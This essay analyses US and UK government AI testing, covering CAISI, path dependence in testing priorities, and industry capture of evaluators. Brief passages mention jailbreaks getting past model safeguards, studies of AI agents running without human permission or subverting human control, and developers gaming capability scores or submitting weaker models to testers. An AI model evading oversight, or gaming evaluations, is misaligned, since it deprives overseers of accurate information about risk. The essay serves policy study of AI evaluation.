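| Test harnesses | Yes | CAISI assessed American and Chinese models | The lead agencies had to develop classified benchmarks |
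| Legal authority | No, only voluntary agreements | CAISI used the agreements to get models before release | Commerce used export controls |

Because CAISI already had test harnesses and agreements, it did not have to spend months building software or negotiating with Anthropic when officials became alarmed about Mythos. This supports the argument that such assets help governments prepare. Being able to test a dangerous model within days was valuable, even if senior officials then ignored the results.

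CAISI did less well as an institution. In 2026 it had trouble keeping its leaders, publishing its findings and getting its advice to decision-makers, all of which a settled body should be able to do. Its technical reputation seems to have survived better. Transformer says many people consider its staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington, and the White House wanted some of them nearby. However, moving people out of an institution can weaken it, even if they keep their skills.

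The lack of legal authority matched the illustrative calculation, in which a commercial program gives no help with legal access. Voluntary agreements, however, gave CAISI access to unreleased models much sooner than 24 months, though CAISI could not have kept that access if a developer had withdrawn it.

Unlike in the calculation, the American government would not have started from nothing without CAISI, because it already had the NSA, with its own experts and secure computers. This is probably why the lead agencies could meet a 60-day deadline for finishing a framework, although running good tests under it is much harder. For hacking, CAISI may have saved only weeks or a few months, but it could save much more time in a field where no other agency has a test team ready.

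### A commercial shield or a safety institute's legacy?

Supporters of commercial measurement can point out that CAISI might not have existed in 2026 without its commercial mandate. The administration had dropped "safety" from the center's name, and a body that looked only for reasons to delay American products would have been an easy target for closure. CAISI could instead describe its work as helping American companies, and it won support from business groups, OpenAI and members of both parties. When Mythos arrived, CAISI was ready to test unreleased models.

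On this account, CAISI's later troubles had more to do with American politics than with measurement. The White House removed Burns partly because of a quarrel with Anthropic, and senior officials competed for control of AI policy. The NSA would probably have led classified cyber tests whatever kind of institution CAISI had been. A pure safety institute might have received the same treatment, or worse.

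Skeptics would reply that commercial measurement did not build the capacity that CAISI used. Its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and TRAINS, its taskforce of government security experts, from that November. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, had led alignment work at OpenAI and joined in 2024. All of this happened before the commercial mandate. CAISI also received less than a fifth of NIST's money for AI research and measurement, and accounts of the June decisions don't mention any contribution from the rest. (Not all of that remaining $45 million was for commercial work.)

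Skeptics can add that when the risk became serious, the president gave the main job to agencies with a security mission. Companies may have been willing to work with CAISI partly because cooperation was voluntary and CAISI was friendly to industry, but those qualities did not give it authority in an emergency. The timing of Lutnick's reported invitation weakens this point a little, because it suggests CAISI was losing control of its own affairs before the June order.

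The two accounts can both be largely right because they compare CAISI with different alternatives. Supporters compare it with what would have remained if the administration had closed the safety institute in 2025, and CAISI looks much better than that. Skeptics compare it with a body that had only done commercial measurement, which might have lacked both the agreements and the staff to test Mythos.

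The argument for commercial measurement needs more support on the second comparison. Premise 2 is that spending on commercial measurement builds the assets, but the events mostly show a commercial mandate protecting assets that a safety program had already built. This suggests that governments with a risk-testing team should consider giving it useful commercial work, especially when risk testing has little support. It is much weaker evidence that governments can start with benchmarks and expect a risk-testing team to grow out of them.

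The May 2026 agreements are the main exception, since CAISI signed them under the commercial mandate. But CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI may have made the other companies more willing to sign. It is hard to know whether they would have agreed to the same terms with a new commercial body that had never tested for dangerous capabilities.

### What would settle the question?

The most useful evidence would show whether the security agencies use CAISI's agreements, tests or staff. The unpublished framework might specify whether a developer has to sign a new contract with the NSA or can extend its CAISI contract. If CAISI's agreements cover the new program, they probably saved a lot of negotiation.

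It would help to know whether the classified process runs on CAISI's software. If the NSA kept CAISI's logging and scoring tools and replaced only the tasks with secret ones, that would be a clear case of carry-over. Records of temporary assignments and joint tests would show whether CAISI's engineers did the work or only commented on it. Five senators asked the administration to explain the roles of CAISI, NIST and the NSA, but a general description of those roles would not answer these questions.

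The age and purpose of each asset also matter. If the NSA uses a test that CAISI built in 2024 to look for dangerous capabilities, this shows the value of early risk testing but is weak evidence about commercial measurement.

| | Security agencies use it | Security agencies do not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Built as a safety institute, before June 2025 | Early risk testing paid off, and the commercial mandate may have protected it | Early risk testing had little effect on the new program |
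| Built since June 2025, mainly for commercial purposes | Commercial measurement prepared the government for risk testing | Commercial measurement may have helped trade, but it did little for the new program |

CAISI's tools for studying attacks on AI agents will be hard to classify, because the center began that work before its mandate changed and companies also need the results. Budget records could help by showing which program paid for each later improvement.

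A scare in biology might reveal more about CAISI's role than further news about hacking would. The June order's classified benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, and the NSA has much less reason to employ people who can judge advice about pathogens. CAISI already tests models for biological risks and can call on the Energy Department's laboratories. If officials thought a new model could help someone make a pathogen, they would have to decide quickly whether to rely on CAISI or start another program elsewhere.

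## Does starting with commercial measurement lock in the wrong priorities?

CAISI began as a safety institute and took on more commercial work later. Advocates of commercial measurement mostly want governments to work in the opposite order, starting with benchmarks and moving to catastrophic risk when they need to. But a few years of commercial work could make that move harder, an effect social scientists call path dependence.

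### How a small early lead can last

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who kept rearranging the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon avoided the jams in other ways, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

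David's explanation begins with touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy those machines. Retraining typists was also expensive, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. New railway lines likewise nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred a different one, according to *Path Dependence*, an article from the economic history site EH.net.

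*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo this. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reprints Arthur's numerical example, part of which appears below.

| Previous adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
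|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technology A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Value of technology B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. That choice makes A slightly more valuable to the next person, and so everyone chooses A. B would have been worth far more if 100 people had chosen it instead.

A new commercial benchmark gives officials something to publish within months. Catastrophic-risk testing is of limited use until a government has specialists, secure laboratories and access to unreleased models. An agency that decides each year what would be most useful that year could therefore keep choosing benchmarks over building the capacity for catastrophic-risk testing.

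Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that such effects are often stronger in politics than in markets. Companies that make bad choices lose money and customers, but a government agency has few competitors and nothing as clear as a price to show that it is doing badly. Politicians also think about the next election, and they would face the difficulties of changing course now, while the benefits might arrive under someone else. People who design public institutions also often make them hard to change so that their opponents can't easily undo them.

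### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think other economists have greatly exaggerated lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they point out that an early choice can last without doing any harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. A choice can also turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. They count lock-in as a real failure only if people had a better option that was known and feasible.

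Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the famous examples of lock-in. The evidence that August Dvorak's keyboard was much faster than QWERTY included a US Navy study, which they say was rigged in favor of Dvorak's keyboard. Dvorak supervised the study. In home video, Sony's Betamax had a two-year head start over VHS but lost because VHS could record for longer. They also note that the owner of technology B in Arthur's table could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later, and that buyers who expected B to become popular might choose it from the start.

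These solutions work less well for government testing. Nobody owns catastrophic-risk testing, so nobody can borrow against its future benefits to pay for its early years. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that bad arrangements may last much longer outside markets, although they cite research that found less path dependence in American state laws than one might expect. When states wrote laws on limited liability companies, the first version of a provision did not usually become the standard one.

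Their definition still helps separate two situations. If a legislature would have funded risk testing directly but chose benchmarks instead, it passed up a better option that was known and feasible. If it would have funded nothing else, starting with benchmarks may have been the best choice available, even if the program later proves hard to redirect. So the path-dependence objection is strongest where premise 5 fails, that is, where the money would otherwise have gone to risk testing.

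### How a testing program could get stuck

New tests are easiest to add when they resemble old ones. A laboratory that already runs a benchmark on medical images has the software, the agreements with developers and the rules for publishing scores, so adding a second medical benchmark might take a few weeks. Testing whether a model helps novices grow a virus would require new experts, new security and probably new agreements.

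Published scores also attract users who will defend them. A hospital group that chooses its software from a government ranking has a reason to complain when the government stops updating the ranking. A risk test mostly benefits members of the public, who may never learn that it prevented anything. Pierson describes this as a general problem with public goods, where everyone benefits whether or not they help, so too few people make the effort.

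Staffing can reinforce the initial priorities. A team of ten benchmark engineers and one biologist will tend to propose projects that suit the engineers, and will find it easier to judge job applicants who are also engineers.

Budgets create similar pressure if they depend on adoption. One NIST-funded manufacturing project aims to use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years. Its managers can report progress toward that goal at every budget hearing. A risk team that finds nothing dangerous has much less to show for its funding, even if the finding is correct and useful.

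Finally, officials may take a high benchmark score as evidence of safety. Even a score of 98% on customers' questions doesn't measure what a model would do for an attacker. Pierson notes that people in complicated political settings tend to accept information that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest. After several years of reassuring scores, officials could come to think they already have a safety program.

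### An illustrative copying model

A simple model shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose a testing body begins with three commercial tests and one risk test, and each new test copies the type of an existing one chosen at random. If *R* of the body's *N* tests are risk tests, the next test is a risk test with probability *R*/*N*.

This is a version of the Pólya urn, a mathematical model that both David and Pierson use to explain path dependence. Someone draws a colored ball at random from an urn and puts it back along with another ball of the same color. At first each draw changes the mix a lot, but later draws hardly change it.

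The expected share of risk tests stays at one quarter. If *R* of the *N* tests so far are risk tests, the expected number after one more test is *R* + *R*/*N*, and dividing this by *N* + 1 gives *R*/*N* again. Individual results vary widely, however. The chance that the long-run share of risk tests is above *x* is (1 − *x*)³, so they have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of ending up as the majority and about a 27% chance of ending up below a tenth of the total.

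The first new test has a large effect.

| First new test | Chance | Expected long-run share of risk tests | Chance that risk tests become the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 75% | 20% | 6.25% |
| Risk | 25% | 40% | 31.25% |

Intervening early also takes far fewer tests. Adding two risk tests at the start would raise the expected share of risk tests from 25% to 50%. If the body already had 100 tests, 25 of them for risk, adding two risk tests would raise the share to only 26.5%. Reaching 50% would require adding 50 risk tests instead of two.

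The model probably understates lock-in by treating the two types of test as equally easy to copy, when commercial tests have more users and need less security. If the body favored whichever type was already common even more strongly, one type could take over almost completely. For example, the body might pick three existing tests at random, with repeats allowed, and copy the type that appeared most often. If a quarter of its tests were risk tests, the chance that the next one was a risk test would then fall from 25% to about 16%.

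In other respects, the model overstates lock-in. AI tests go out of date quickly, so a body has to replace many of them every year and can change its priorities as it does. Typists, by contrast, could use the same skill for decades. Counting tests is also a crude measure of priorities, because one large biology trial may cost more than dozens of small benchmarks.

The model also leaves out crises, which can reset priorities. If the body had 40 tests, ten of them for risk, an emergency program that added ten more risk tests would raise their share from 25% to 40%. In an interview with Transformer, Charlie Bullock described AI legislation as a "punctuated equilibria" process, in which long quiet periods end in short bursts of activity. Pierson likewise expects institutions to change when something overwhelms the forces that keep them stable.

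A crisis may not change the testing body itself, though. After Mythos, the president gave the main cyber job to security agencies instead of CAISI. Governments can get away from the wrong priorities by starting again in other agencies. That may be the right decision, but it wastes much of the preparation that commercial measurement was supposed to provide.

### Where NIST's AI money goes

NIST's budget offers some evidence on whether commercial work is crowding out risk work. In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two centers with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. One center promotes AI in manufacturing, and the other develops AI agents that detect and respond to cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water plants. NIST also planned to spend up to $70 million over five years on an institute for AI in manufacturing, with at least as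 much coming from other sources.

NIST said in August 2026 that the efforts at both centers were two-year sprints. If NIST spends the $20 million evenly over that time, the centers will cost $10 million a year, the same as CAISI's annual appropriation. The manufacturing institute could add as much as $14 million a year.

| NIST project | Approximate federal money per year | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
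| Two MITRE centers | $10 million, if spread over two years | Adoption in manufacturing; defense against cyberattacks |
| Manufacturing institute | Up to $14 million | Adoption and stronger supply chains |
| CAISI | About $15 million in 2026, including a federal loan | Both commercial measurement and risk testing |

Judging by these figures, NIST seems to be spending at least as much on putting AI to use as on testing the most advanced models. But the figures are a rough guide to the balance between commercial measurement and risk testing. Much of the MITRE money pays for building AI tools rather than measuring them, and the infrastructure center could reduce the damage from a large cyberattack. CAISI's money also pays for some purely commercial work. NIST's March 2026 slides describe planned CAISI evaluation projects that would lower barriers to adoption in healthcare, finance and education.

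The slides give no staff figures, but they show that risk testing continued for at least nine months under the commercial mandate. If commercial work was displacing risk work, it had not displaced much of it by then.

It is harder to tell whether NIST's commercial projects took money from risk testing. NIST said it would use existing resources for the MITRE work, so that money could presumably have paid for something else. But NIST did not say in its announcement what else it had considered, and the alternative might have been another manufacturing project. There is also little evidence that commercial work helps pay for risk testing. CAISI's loan came from a fund for modernizing government technology, so an agency with ordinary duties may be able to get money that a pure safety institute could not. However, it is unclear which of CAISI's projects the loan pays for.

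### Britain started with the risk

Britain took the direct route. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as 18 weeks old at the end of October 2023, so it must have begun in late June. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test new types of AI to learn what each model could do.

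The AI Safety Institute began testing quickly. In early 2024, after almost eight months of operation, it reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release. By May it had more than 30 technical staff and had tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and the ability to act autonomously, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It found that even basic jailbreaks could get around the models' safeguards.

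The AI Security Institute says on its website that it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Transformer puts the institute's total staff at more than three times CAISI's, well short of the tenfold difference that an American trade group claimed.

Britain's experience weakens the middle version of the argument, that commercial measurement shortens the wait for credible results. Under the assumptions of the illustrative calculation, a government starting from nothing would need 24 to 33 months, but Britain began testing before release in less than eight. It avoided the longest job, getting legal access, by persuading companies to cooperate. A commercial program can save at most eight months if the direct route takes only that long.

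However, starting to test is much easier than testing well. Britain ran its first tests long before its large study of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Britain also had strong support from the prime minister's office and hosted an international summit at which leading companies agreed to testing. A government without that support might take far longer, and the argument for commercial measurement is mainly about such governments.

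Path dependence can also favor risk testing. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, plans to give UK AISI £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. That is 9% less than in 2025/26, but a four-year budget line is harder to remove than a one-year experiment. Britain was able to fund ordinary measurement as well. The same plan gives the National Measurement System, which supports measurement of all kinds, £130 million in 2025/26 and slightly more each year after that.

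UK AISI, which started with risk, has also broadened its work. It released its test harness for anyone to use, and its research now covers human influence and society's resilience as well as cyberattacks. A risk-testing body can also get locked into the wrong priorities, for instance by preparing for last year's most worrying threat. But nothing in the British case suggests that useful general tools have to come first.

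### How much time is left?

Some forecasters expect AI to outperform human experts at most tasks by 2027 or 2028, while others don't expect this until well into the 2030s or later. The argument for starting with commercial measurement depends on who is right, because converting a commercial measurement program to test for catastrophic risk takes time.

Suppose a government with no testing program chooses a route in January 2027. The direct route takes eight months, as it did in Britain, so testing begins in September 2027. The commercial route takes 18 months to build a good benchmark program and, again with invented numbers, four months to convert it, so testing begins in November 2028. Only the direct route would have testing in place if dangerous models arrive in mid-2028, but both would if they arrive in 2035, and by then the commercial program would also have served other purposes for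 years.

A government that already has a commercial program can begin risk testing in four months instead of eight. This helps only if it has between four and eight months' warning, because with less it would be late anyway, and with more it could start from nothing and still be in time. The program would save more time on tests that take longer to develop, such as trials with people, if it had already run similar trials.

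If catastrophic risks are expected soon, it therefore makes more sense to fund risk testing now and to expand bodies such as CAISI that already do some of it. Cybersecurity testing is already needed, because officials were worried enough about Mythos in 2026 to restrict access to it.

If AI progress is slow, a government has more time to convert a commercial program to risk testing, but the program also has more time to gather users, staff and habits that make conversion difficult. In the copying model, a government that waits until the body has 100 tests must add 25 times as many risk tests as one that acts at the start to reach an equal split. So even a government that expects decades of slow progress has a reason to include some risk testing from the beginning.

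### Keeping the program open to change

Supporters of commercial measurement can reply that legislatures can rewrite their mandates. Some changes may not need a new law, as when NIST's face recognition team turned to demographic errors. Pierson accepts that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as when Britain adopted the metric system. But he adds that this change was fairly cheap, and that the main difficulty was getting people to switch together. Hiring weapons specialists and building secure laboratories would cost much more.

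A law could require a review of the program's priorities on a fixed date. The House's CAISI bill, H.R. 9363, would expire after five years, so Congress would have to reconsider CAISI then. Five years is a long wait if dangerous models could arrive in two. A review could happen sooner if it were triggered by, for example, a model passing a stated level of hacking ability. The program would need a risk test to trigger that review, so it could not be purely commercial.

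Reserving part of the budget for risk may be the simplest protection. Suppose each new test in the copying model has a 10% chance of being a compulsory risk test, and otherwise copies an existing one as before. By the time the body has 100 tests, the expected share of risk tests is about 45%, compared with 25% without the rule. The effect is this large because later tests copy the reserved ones. In a real agency, however, commercial staff might not copy the reserved tests, and officials might treat the 10% as a maximum.

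The most serious reply is that direct funding may be unavailable. An administration that removed "safety" from CAISI's name might not have paid for a new safety institute, and a benchmark program is better than nothing. The American evidence is mixed, because the same administration asked CAISI for national security tests and then gave other agencies a new cyber testing program.

Where direct funding is unavailable, a reserve inside a commercial program could be easier to win than a separate institute, because it requires no new agency and can be small. Ten percent of the money that NIST announced or planned for the MITRE centers and the manufacturing institute would be up to $9 million, enough for four biology trials like the one in 2025, which cost $1.9 million.

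## Can the companies being measured come to control the measures?

Reserving part of a commercial program for risk testing won't help much if AI companies can influence what the program tests and publishes. A measurement agency needs access to their models, competes with them for engineers and often relies on their support in Congress. A program that exists to help these companies may be especially exposed to industry capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the firms it measures or oversees.

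### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how industries shape regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments can give an industry benefits such as subsidies, higher prices and protection from new competitors. A firm that stands to gain millions from these benefits will spend money to get them, while each member of the public usually loses too little to fight back. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

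One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks. They also tended to do so where the railroads' average haul was longer, so trucks competed with the railroads less.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people diagnose capture too easily, and they ask for stronger proof. Suppose a testing agency stops checking whether models can help people grow viruses, soon after developers complain about the test. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic alleging capture would have to explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the developers intended this and plausibly caused it. If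 the agency dropped the test because every model now gets full marks, that would not be capture, even though the developers got what they wanted.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites economist Ernesto Dal Bó's much looser definition, which covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Almost all successful lobbying would count. The stricter definition is more useful here because testers need some help from companies, and a company's advice can be right. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption. Officials who depend on a company for most of what they know may come to see things its way.

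*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports what 17 AI policy experts said about how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials work on), 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts worried mostly about weak or absent regulation, and about rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

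These interviews are evidence of what experts believe, and don't establish that companies changed a particular policy. Among other remedies, Wei and colleagues propose more technical expertise in government, which commercial measurement is supposed to build. An agency that can run its own tests has less need to rely on a company's claims. So commercial measurement could reduce capture by giving officials knowledge, even as it increases their contact with industry.

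### Seats on standards committees

Companies may gain more by influencing a standard than by influencing the people who check products against it. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail of its product rules to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined who sits on the two bodies' joint AI committee. Its main finding was that companies and consultancies accounted for 55% of the 143 members, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025).

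The campaigners complained that the standards bodies published no minutes or list of participants, which also makes the campaigners' count hard for others to check. The standards bodies replied in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle and that every meeting began with a reminder of their code of conduct. The campaigners later complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, and the European Commission had to explain how it ensures transparency and accountability.

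The count shows that companies had plenty of opportunity to shape the standards, but not that they used it against the public interest. National standards bodies, not individual committee members, cast the formal votes. A stronger study would compare successive drafts and identify who proposed each change that weakened a requirement.

Two legal scholars, Yeung and Shaw, still think the risk of industry influence is serious enough to change how standards are set. They want the European Commission to preside over "common specifications" for digital products that attract significant political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. NIST's zero drafts are a milder version of the same idea. Public employees write the first text, so companies have to argue for changes instead of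 starting with their own version.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena, a popular commercial ranking, shows how companies can gain an advantage without changing the test. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). A lead of 100 points means that users are expected to prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

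*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the operators of Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several versions of their own in the real ranking and found that a developer could gain an advantage even by submitting identical or nearly identical versions. The operators disputed the findings and said they had been open about testing unreleased models.

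Choosing the best of several scores tends to overstate a model's performance. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, and random error typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high.

In a dangerous-capability test, the developer would choose the lowest score instead. Suppose a model's true score on a biology test is 50%, the random error is 5 points, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 45%. The lowest of ten scores would average about 42%, so the developer could publish a score below the threshold for a model that should have triggered the safeguards.

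Chatbot Arena was not a public body, so this was not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But it had a reason to accommodate large developers, because few people would consult a ranking that lacked the best-known models. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation also relies on voluntary participation. Publishing a score for every version that a developer submits would prevent developers from choosing which scores appear, though some might then stay away.

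### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who study catastrophic risk also depend on developers, and the nonprofit METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of confidential information. They had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own confidential information or leave the project without anyone outside finding out.

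METR says its need for good relations with companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each omission may have been reasonable. The omissions are still good evidence that dependence on access influences what the public learns, even when the evaluator has no product to sell.

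In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators received access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

The first major result showed how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, particularly for a report on how to speed up AI research, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgment.

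OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in some ways. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company studying whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rules for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

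| | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company reject a conclusion? | No | No | Not simply for being unfavorable |
| What can it redact? | Its confidential information | Any non-public information | Confidential information, by request |
| What can evaluators say about redactions? | METR noted those it judged highly relevant | Whether they occurred and whether findings depended on them significantly | How they affect the conclusions |
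| Notable limit | A company could leave silently | Most of the best evidence stayed private | Employees' statements need confirmation |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

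These private arrangements show what developers will concede when nobody can compel them, though they are not examples of government capture. A government tester that relies on voluntary access may have to accept similar terms. A right to report that a company redacted important evidence is valuable because officials can then ask for that evidence themselves. Apollo's right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions is even more valuable.

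### Money and jobs

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If Anthropic spends $1 billion evenly over that period, it will spend $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's annual appropriation. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

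Transluce, another nonprofit working inside OpenAI, publishes more detail about its income. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that personal donations from OpenAI employees provided 6% of its revenue in 2025, and those from Anthropic employees provided 32%. It received nothing directly from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Staff may not evaluate a developer in which they have a significant financial interest, and the policy requires Transluce to disclose funding from immediate competitors when it publishes findings. These rules seem sensible, but 38% is a large share of revenue, and most of it came from employees of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which Transluce is now assessing.

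An evaluator may also hope that a developer will buy it or hire its staff. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four outside evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

The best evidence on job moves comes from other fields. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US patent office, which is part of the Commerce Department, like NIST, granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015), a study of 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator, found that the prospect of private work was mostly associated with tougher enforcement. The lawyers may have wanted to show future employers how good they were.

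AI evaluators could respond to either incentive. Finding a serious flaw in a company's model is a good way to impress its security team, but publicly criticizing the company's decisions is probably less effective. CAISI's head of AI safety used to work at OpenAI, but former industry staff also bring knowledge of how models work. A ban on hiring them would make it harder to recruit evaluators, who are already scarce. A waiting period before staff test a former employer's models, or join a company they recently tested, would hinder recruitment less. OpenAI's rules for its outside evaluators include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

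### A certified product that was not the approved product

Conformity assessment has a well-documented case of a check failing badly when the manufacturer paid for it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on the implants. PIP chose and paid the certifier, as medical device makers in Europe normally do.

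For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures. Inspectors from the French regulator visited the factory in March 2010, found the fraud and took the implants off the market. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

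European law required TÜV, the certifier, to assess PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design file and visit periodically to check that PIP followed the system. The law allowed unannounced visits, but TÜV announced all eight of the visits it made between 1998 and 2008. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before TÜV arrived.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take every step needed to fulfill its obligations. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim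 that June. French courts reached conflicting decisions, but in May 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

This case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. PIP succeeded mainly by lying, and there is little sign that it persuaded TÜV to lower its standards. But the fee gave TÜV no reason to do more than the law required, which was mostly to check what PIP chose to show it.

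A dishonest AI developer could likewise give testers a weaker model than the one it later releases. To detect this, testers could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. They would need continued access to do so, much as TÜV would have needed the invoices. The EU's 2017 medical device law now requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, though manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

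Congress funds NIST, so NIST does not have TÜV's conflict of interest. The private auditors in the draft Great American AI Act would be much closer to TÜV's position, because developers would hire them. However, they would have the right to see unredacted records, which would avoid some of the weaknesses of the PIP inspections.

### Would direct risk testing avoid the problem?

Direct funding would not end testers' dependence on companies. UK AISI started with risk testing and also relies on voluntary access, and METR made its concessions while studying loss of control. If a developer can withdraw its model, the tester has a reason to keep the developer happy, whatever the test measures. This influence is therefore more a reason to give testers a legal right to access models than a reason to oppose commercial measurement.

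A commercial mandate does add some pressure to please developers. When a program counts participating companies as a measure of success, its managers have a reason to avoid offending them and may think of them as customers. But commercial measurement also attracts buyers, who want accurate scores and may resist a developer's attempts to inflate them. Organized interests can balance one another in this way, as farmers and railroads did in Stigler's study, but few groups have a similar interest in defending risk tests.

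Companies also sometimes ask for stronger public testers. ABC News reports that OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is evidence against the idea that companies always want weak oversight. OpenAI may have thought that its models would do well, that a competent national tester would calm the public, or that CAISI would be easier to deal with than many state regulators. It may also have been worried about the risks.

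More money for a voluntary tester does not by itself give it more power over developers. H.R. 9363 would fund CAISI but limit how governments could use what developers tell it. A company could support the funding because of those limits. Support for compulsory access would be better evidence that a developer wanted a tester it could not control.

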